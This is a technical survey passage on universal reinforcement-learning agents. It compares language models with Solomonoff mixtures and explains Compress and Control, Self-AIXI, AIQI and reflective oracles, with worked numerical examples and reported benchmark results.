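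A language model also differs structurally from a universal mixture. A Transformer's context window is finite, so the model eventually loses evidence that a mixture would keep in its posterior weights. It also computes each forecast in a fixed number of layers. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a network would naively need s layers to reproduce programs that run for s steps, although networks can find shortcuts for some computations. A language model can do more sequential computation by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Even so, as with the speed priors, no predictor with limited computing time can learn every sequence that programs can produce within the same limit.

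Another difference is that human training text doesn't cover the outputs of all programs, and no prompt can give weight to a source that had none in the training mixture. But Grau-Moya and colleagues consider human text much closer to the tasks people care about than the output of random programs, so a less universal prior can be more useful. Young and Witbrock propose that Transformers may be closer to mixtures of simpler machines, such as automata with a fixed number of states, which Transformers learn more easily than programs that need unlimited memory.

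The evidence best supports the claim that a large language model roughly approximates a mixture over the sources of its training data. Its success with images and audio suggests that this mixture is broad. But no test has shown that the mixture weights its sources by program length, and no one can measure how far the model's predictions are from those of Solomonoff induction, because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable.

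### Using a trained network in a planner

A network meets some of a planner's requirements easily. It can sample a possible future one symbol at a time and update its forecasts within that future. Its parameters don't change, so returning to the real history only requires restoring the stored context. But sampling takes a lot of computation. The maze agent from the section on AIXI simulated up to 5,000 percepts for each decision. If each percept took 100 tokens, a language model would have to generate up to 500,000 tokens for one action. If a language model instead writes a program to serve as the world model, the planner can run that program without generating these tokens.

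Networks can learn about an environment's state from prediction alone. Genewein and colleagues describe a language model that was trained only on lists of Othello moves and developed an internal representation of the board. But such a representation doesn't ensure that a network's forecasts are right for the actions a planner wants to compare.

One difficulty is that recorded actions can reveal things the agent does not know. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the training data come from experts who know where it is and open the correct door 95% of the time. In these records, the prize follows 95% of the time whichever door is chosen, so the network predicts a prize with probability 0.95 after either action. An agent that chooses blindly gets the prize only half the time. If looking behind the doors first reduces its reward by 0.1, then looking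 is worth 0.9 and choosing blindly is worth 0.5. A planner that relies on the network values a blind choice at 0.95, so it never looks.

The network treats the agent's action as evidence about where the prize is, whereas AIXI's environment models treat actions only as inputs. Leaving the actions out of the training loss does not solve the problem, because the network's percept forecasts still depend on the action in the same misleading way. The problem does not arise if the recorded agent chose its actions at random or based them only on the history that the network receives. Given that history, each action then had the same probability in every possible environment, so the probability cancels out of Bayes' rule. Genewein and colleagues describe a proposal by Pedro Ortega for a universal mixture in which only the world's responses, not the agent's actions, change the posterior weights. Nobody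 has tested it in practice.

Even when the training data includes random actions, planning leads to histories that are rare in that data. With four actions, a particular ten-step plan occurs in one of 4^10 (1,048,576) random sequences, which makes it as rare as the 20-bit environment in the earlier example. An average gap of 0.001 bits allows a gap of about 1,049 bits on this plan, enough for the network to be completely wrong about it.

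The planner looks for the highest predicted return, so it also tends to select plans whose returns the network overestimates. Suppose the network correctly predicts a return of 0.5 for each of 99 plans, but predicts a return of 1 for one other plan whose true return is 0. The average error across the 100 plans is only 0.01, yet the planner chooses the worthless plan every time. A larger search is more likely to find such a plan.

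An exact mixture can also be wrong about an untried plan, but if it contains the true environment, its error bound still holds when the agent tries the plan. A network with fixed parameters has no such guarantee outside its training distribution. Further training on the agent's experience can correct predictions that are too high for a plan, because the agent tries the plan and observes the results. Predictions that are too low may persist because the agent avoids the plan, as in the example with actions A and B.

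Benchmarks of language models as agents show a related gap between knowledge and action. LMAct, which Genewein and colleagues review, gave models up to a million tokens of expert demonstrations in six tasks, including chess, tic-tac-toe and a grid world. The models could explain how to play tic-tac-toe optimally but often failed to play that way, and more demonstrations frequently made no difference. In BALROG, a set of six game environments, even the best models made only modest progress. Both benchmarks tested models that newer ones have since replaced. They also scored the models' actions, so a poor result could come from bad forecasts or from bad use of good ones. The forecasts would need a separate test before a planner could rely on them, above all for actions that experts avoid.

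A long-lived agent accumulates more experience than its network's context window can hold. If each step takes 1,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens holds the last 1,000 steps, while CTW keeps counts from the agent's entire past. The agent can store older experience in the network by continuing to train it, but this may damage what the network learned before. Li and Teng analyse the common remedy of mixing new data with old. If the new data make up a share λ and the network comes within η bits of the combined mixture, the bound on the average excess error is of order log 1/λ + η/λ for the new tasks and log 1/(1 − λ) + η/(1 − λ) for the old ones. With equal shares, both bounds are small.

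These bounds apply to averages over many separate sequences, but an agent has a single history that keeps getting longer. Li and Teng leave open the problem of handling sequences longer than those in training. They suggest continuing to train the network as new observations arrive, guided by the minimum description length principle, which is to choose the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data.

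An agent can also limit the damage by combining the network with an exact predictor. If a Bayesian mixture gives the network and CTW a weight of 1/2 each, its total log loss on any history exceeds that of the better one by at most one bit. In the rare-prefix construction, where the network treats 1,048 predictable symbols as coin flips, the mixture would soon put most of its weight on CTW if a small tree could predict those symbols. The planner can use this mixture like any other, but the bound again doesn't cover actions that the agent never tries.

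## Predicting returns or one's own actions instead of percepts

Most of the agents described so far forecast percepts and use a planner to estimate returns from them. The planner uses the forecasts only to compare actions, and errors build up when it simulates many steps. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 gets 80 steps in a row right only 45% of the time. An agent can avoid the simulation by predicting the return of each action directly. It can also keep the simulation but predict its own later actions instead of searching for the best ones.

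### Estimating returns with compression models

Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014), in *Compress and Control*, turn any model that gives probabilities to states, including a file compressor, into an estimate of return. Their method assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next and that the agent follows a fixed policy. Given the state s and the action a, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate the distribution of the return z over the next m steps:

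P(z | s, a) = P(s | z, a) P(z | a) / Σ(z′) P(s | z′, a) P(z′ | a).

The value of the action is the average of z under this distribution.

The agent groups its past states by the action a it took in each state and the return z that followed, and trains a separate model on each group. The model for a given z and a assigns the current state s the probability P(s | z, a). A simpler model estimates P(z | a) from how often each return followed each action.

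Suppose that in Pong, moving up has led to a point within the horizon 20% of the time and to nothing otherwise. The model trained on screens that preceded a point gives the current screen a probability of 2^(−100), and the model for the other screens gives it 2^(−104). The first probability is 16 times the second, so the odds of a point rise from 1:4 to 4:1, and moving up has a value of 0.8. Both models may describe the screen badly, but an error that lowers both probabilities by the same factor cancels out.

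The estimates converge to the true values if there are finitely many states, the agent keeps returning to all of them, and the models converge. CTW meets the last condition. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that uses the estimates to choose better actions, because that changes its policy.

Such an agent nevertheless did well at Atari games. It took the action with the highest estimate, except when it acted at random, which it did 100% of the time at first and 2% by the end. It looked 80 steps (about five seconds) ahead and played for two million steps. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, its final average was 3.3 with a count-based model of screen regions, −0.1 with Lempel–Ziv compression and −17.9 with logistic regression. With the context trees that can skip irrelevant variables, it learned a nearly optimal policy for Pong and played Freeway and Q*bert competitively.

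Veness and colleagues also gave the same context trees to a planner that simulated future screens. Its best version never scored above −14 in Pong and did no better than random in the other two games, although it used far more computation. The researchers think it is too early to generalise from this result. Still, both agents used the same predictor, which suggests that a model can be good enough to tell promising states from bad ones but too inaccurate to simulate with.

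The method suits problems with few possible returns, because it needs a model for every combination of return and action. If each reward is 0 or 1, the sum of 80 rewards has 81 possible values. With discounting, each reward sequence can give a different return, so there can be up to 2⁸⁰ returns, or about 10²⁴. One remedy is to divide the range of returns into intervals.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses its current action by working out the best action in every possible future. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) presents Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of this work with prediction. Self-AIXI keeps the mixture ξ over environments and predicts its own actions with a second mixture, ζ, over policies, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each action.

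Leaving out discounting, the value of action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = Σ(e) ξ(e | h a) × [r + Σ(a′) ζ(a′ | h a e) Q(h a e, a′)].

This is the expected return if the agent takes a now and later acts as ζ predicts. It averages over a′, whereas AIXI's recursion takes the maximum. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q, so its only maximum is over the current action. It can estimate the average over later actions by sampling futures, without searching a tree for the best ones.

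By this estimate, the chosen action is at least as good as what ζ would do on average. ζ then learns from that action, so later calculations are based on better behaviour, which can lead to further improvements. Over time, these single-step improvements can replace deep planning.

Whether the agent explores depends on how likely it thinks it is to act well afterwards. In the earlier two-step example, where A is safe and B reveals the environment, let p be the probability that ζ assigns to the better second action, given what the agent knows by then. Starting with A is worth 0.9 + 0.1p and starting with B is worth 0.6 + 0.5p, so the agent tries B only if p is above 3/4. At p = 1, the values are 1.0 and 1.1, the same as AIXI's. At p = 1/2, the agent takes A and doesn't find out how well it would have used the result of B.

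*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a similar case called "sink or swim". An agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could choose to sink. If it isn't certain that it will swim, it may never jump, and then it never learns that it can trust itself.

Catt and colleagues prove that the gap between the Bayes-optimal value and Self-AIXI's value goes to zero in expectation, but only under an assumption that limits how much larger the gap can be after the worst choice of action than after the agent's usual ones. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition in all but exotic classes. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion. Wyeth proposed a replacement theorem based on a more transparent condition, but Wyeth's post now marks that theorem as broken. The original proof also requires a policy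 class that contains Self-AIXI's own policy, and Catt and colleagues do not construct one.

An experiment tested self-prediction by changing one part of MC-AIXI-CTW. The original agent's simulations continue with random actions, while the new version drew these actions from a second CTW model that predicted the agent's own behaviour. After 10,000 steps with 500 simulations per decision, the new version's average reward was 1.08 in the cheese maze, against −1.0 for the original. It was 0.5 against −0.29 in the tiger problem and 0.24 against 0 in the 4×4 grid. The two versions did not differ significantly in biased rock-paper-scissors or Kuhn poker. These results are evidence that self-prediction helps a planner, though each comes from a single run. They don't show that it can replace a planner, because the new version still used tree search.

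### Predicting actions and percepts together

Self-AIXI has separate mixtures for itself and its environment. Meulemans and colleagues use one mixture over "universes", which are programs that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's own actions then count as evidence about the world and change the weights of the universes.

This approach is designed for environments with other learning agents. Those agents change over time, so a method that repeats what worked in the past relies on outdated experience. They also predict the agent's behaviour, so the agent has to predict their predictions, and so on without end. A Bayesian mixture can anticipate the changes if it includes models of learners. If the mixture contains the true universe, its forecasts converge even while the other agents are still learning, and the agents' predictions of one another become consistent.

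Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same rewards as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, otherwise 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator). In one universe, the opponent is a copy of the agent that always makes the same choice. In another, the opponent cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does. Both universes have a weight of 1/2 and give the agent's own cooperation a probability of 1/2, so its choice leaves their weights unchanged. Given that the agent cooperates, its expected reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Given that it defects, its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75, so it cooperates. An agent like AIXI would take the opponent's chance of cooperating as 1/2 for either action and defect, expecting 2.5 instead of 1.5.

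This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own action as evidence about the world and picks the action that predicts the best outcome. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior based on program length gives weight to universes containing similar agents. If an agent's code takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000.

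Under the grain-of-truth condition, they prove that such agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is nearly a best response given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to other agents' actions. These beliefs may be wrong about actions that nobody takes, so the theorem does not guarantee cooperation.

### AIQI

The agents of Catt and Meulemans still predict percepts, but AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction") predicts only returns. Kim and Lee presented it in 2026 as the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments. A model-free agent learns the values of actions without a model of the environment.

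AIQI works with the discounted return over the next H steps,

(1 − γ) × (rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1) rₜ₊ₕ₋₁),

where the subscript h stands for H. It rounds this number down to a multiple of 1/M, so only finitely many returns are possible. Given the history and a candidate action, a mixture of return predictors gives the probability of each rounded return z.

The mixture can learn to predict returns only if the history contains past returns. Each action's return should come directly after it, where the agent needs the forecast, but the agent learns that return only H − 1 steps later. Suppose H = 3 and the agent is about to act at step 10. The return of step 8 includes the reward of step 10, which has not arrived yet. A sequence with a return after every action would therefore have gaps just before the present, where the mixture would have nothing to condition on.

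AIQI avoids the gaps by inserting returns only every N steps, where N is at least H. With N = 3, the history before the forecast at step 10 ends in

… a₇ z₇ e₇ a₈ e₈ a₉ e₉ a₁₀,

and the next symbol to predict is z₁₀. The return z₇ needs only the rewards of steps 7, 8 and 9, which the agent already has. At step 11, AIQI uses another sequence, with returns at steps 2, 5 and 8. It needs N mixtures in total, and each one learns from only one in N of the returns.

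Within each mixture, Bayes' rule updates the weights of the return predictors as usual. The estimated value of an action is

Q(h, a) = Σ(z) z × Σ(φ) w(φ | h) φ(z | h a),

where φ runs over the return predictors and w(φ | h) is the posterior weight of φ. For example, suppose that an action's return is either 0.8 or 0. One predictor gives 0.8 a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.2, and their weights are equal. The action's value is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. If the return turns out to be 0.8, the weights become 9/11 and 2/11, and the value for the next such action rises to 0.62.

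AIQI picks a random action with probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. Without random actions, it could settle on A in the two-action example and never learn the return of B. Its near-optimality also depends on forecasts for short sequences of actions that it would otherwise rarely choose. With |A| available actions, each sequence of k actions has a probability of at least (τ/|A|)^k, so a persistent forecasting error after such a sequence eventually shows up in the data.

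### How close AIQI comes to the optimum

Kim and Lee prove that for any ε > 0, AIQI can come within ε of the best possible value. With probability 1, the gap eventually stays at or below any number larger than ε. The settings must satisfy:

- τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10
- M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ))
- H is long enough that later rewards carry at most ε(1 − γ)/10 of the total weight
- N ≥ H + log(ε/5)/log γ

The proof has four steps:

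1. The mixtures' forecasts converge to the true distribution of returns along AIQI's own history.
2. Because of the random actions, the forecasts also become accurate on average in hypothetical futures of up to N − H steps.
3. AIQI's preferred action is therefore nearly the best one in those futures, assuming that it later acts as usual.
4. If changing one action at a time gains almost nothing for many steps, the whole policy is nearly optimal, since discounting makes the remaining future unimportant.

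The second step requires N to be larger than H, so that the agent already knows all the inserted returns when it considers a hypothetical future.

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the conditions allow random actions on 0.1% of steps and require at least 1,000 return levels, a horizon of 66 steps and an interval of 104. With two actions, the proof applies only after the mixtures' error has fallen below about 10^(−129), because each step that departs from the usual behaviour can multiply the error by 2,000. The theorem therefore describes behaviour in the limit and does not indicate how long learning takes in practice.

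AIQI never stops taking random actions, so it never quite reaches the optimum. The randomness can also be dangerous, because if a short sequence of actions leads into a trap from any situation, AIQI will eventually take that sequence.

The same proof works for Self-AIXI with random actions added, without the disputed assumption. In "sink or swim", the agent sometimes jumps in by chance and finds that it swims, although a random action in the water could also drown it.

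### A class that contains its own agent

The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must contain the true distribution of AIQI's returns. This condition is circular because the returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the mixtures, which depend on the predictors they contain. Adding the missing predictor can change the agent's actions and therefore its returns, so the new predictor is no longer correct. AIXI does not have this problem in a computable environment, because its models predict percepts for given actions.

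*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every policy in the class cooperates until a fixed step or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these policies is again one of them, so a Bayesian agent stays within the class. If we add tit-for-tat, the best response can be outside the class, and the grain of truth is lost.

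Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, solve the problem for a very large class. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?" The program can use random bits and ask the oracle questions, including questions about itself.

A reflective oracle can be asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and it may answer at random when the probability equals p. This avoids a paradox when programs ask about themselves. For example, a program could ask whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the answers are consistent. The oracle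 also divides the probability that a program never halts between its possible outputs, so every program defines a proper probability measure.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, A and B. If their values lie between 0 and 1, the agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ + ½(value of A − value of B), and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than ½. For values of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which settles ties that an ordinary program might never resolve.

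Now let the class contain every return predictor that a program with access to the oracle can compute to any desired precision, and suppose that the environment is computable in the same way. With suitable prior weights, the mixture is also computable in this way. AIQI then needs only the mixture, the oracle and random bits to choose its actions, so it is no more powerful than the programs that compute the predictors, and its true return distribution is also in the class.

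*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction to provide the policy class that Self-AIXI lacked. Wyeth adds that with a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's separate mixtures and a joint mixture over actions and percepts agree up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore learn that its actions and percepts are related, and an agent with a joint mixture can learn that they are unrelated.

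No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit computable. Their algorithm searches through partial oracles. At stage k, it takes the first k questions, runs each program for at most k steps, and checks whether a set of approximate answers is consistent. As k grows, the answers approach those of a reflective oracle. The theory also assumes that interacting agents all use the same oracle, which is hard to justify if different people built them.

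### AIQI-CTW against MC-AIXI-CTW

Kim and Lee built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses one CTW model for each of the N sequences. The models update only on the bits of the returns and treat everything else as context. The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, because they set N equal to H without the extra steps that the proof needs, and because bounded context trees can't generally represent an agent whose choices depend on counts from its entire history.

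The paper compares the agent with MC-AIXI-CTW on three games, with eight random seeds each, and plots average reward against wall-clock time. Both agents used the same context depths and horizons. The table compares MC-AIXI-CTW's search budget in these experiments with its budget in the original tests.

| Game | Horizon | Possible returns in AIQI-CTW | Rival's simulations per decision | In the original tests |
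|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 9 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 9 | 200 | 250 |
| 4×4 grid | 12 | 13 | 40 | 500 |

AIQI-CTW earned more reward in the same computing time in all three games because it needs far fewer bit predictions per decision. In a rough count for rock-paper-scissors, the nine possible returns fit into four bits, so AIQI-CTW makes at most 15 single-bit predictions for each of its three actions, or 45 in total. MC-AIXI-CTW samples 3,200 bits per decision, because it runs 200 simulations of four steps with four percept bits per step.

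The comparison also favours AIQI-CTW because it ran for 100,000 steps, while Kim and Lee stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 to keep the running time manageable. The original MC-AIXI-CTW needed five million steps to play Kuhn poker optimally. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. Their test supports using AIQI-CTW in agents that must act quickly, but not in agents that can spend a lot of computation on each action and have little experience to learn from.

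### Values that belong to one policy

A return predictor learns how well an action turned out when a particular policy chose the later actions. Kim and Lee show that this can mislead AIQI if another policy produced the data. Their counterexample consists of short episodes with a reward only at the end. Here is a version with three steps and two actions:

- Three 1s in a row earn a reward of 1.
- Any other episode that starts with action 1 earns 0.
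- An episode that starts with action 2 earns 0.3.

The best policy always takes action 1. But suppose an earlier policy chose its first action at random and, after starting with action 1, completed the sequence only 15% of the time. In the data from that policy, starting with action 1 is worth 0.15 and starting with action 2 is worth 0.3. AIQI learns these values correctly and so prefers action 2, and more data from the same policy only makes it more certain.

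An environment model trained on the same records can learn that three 1s always earn a reward of 1. A planner can then choose this sequence every time, even though the earlier policy rarely completed it. Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies covers Bayes-optimal agents that learn from another policy's experience. AIQI has no such guarantee, even allowing for a small margin of error.

AIQI can correct the mistake once it acts for itself, but old data may slow it down. After a first 1, the records already favour continuing with 1s, so AIQI would usually complete the sequence. If its predictor averages all returns and the old data include 10,000 episodes that started with action 1, AIQI needs about 2,140 successful new episodes with that start before action 1 looks better than action 2. If 1% of its actions are random, only one episode in 200 starts with action 1, so this takes about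 430,000 episodes. A mixture that allows for abrupt changes could learn faster.

The same loss occurs when the goal changes. Suppose an agent has learned its way through a maze and someone moves the cheese. An agent with a percept model can keep its knowledge of the walls and plan a new route once it finds the cheese. AIQI has to learn new returns along the whole route, because its value for each action is a single number that combines the layout of the maze, the old position of the cheese and the agent's habits.
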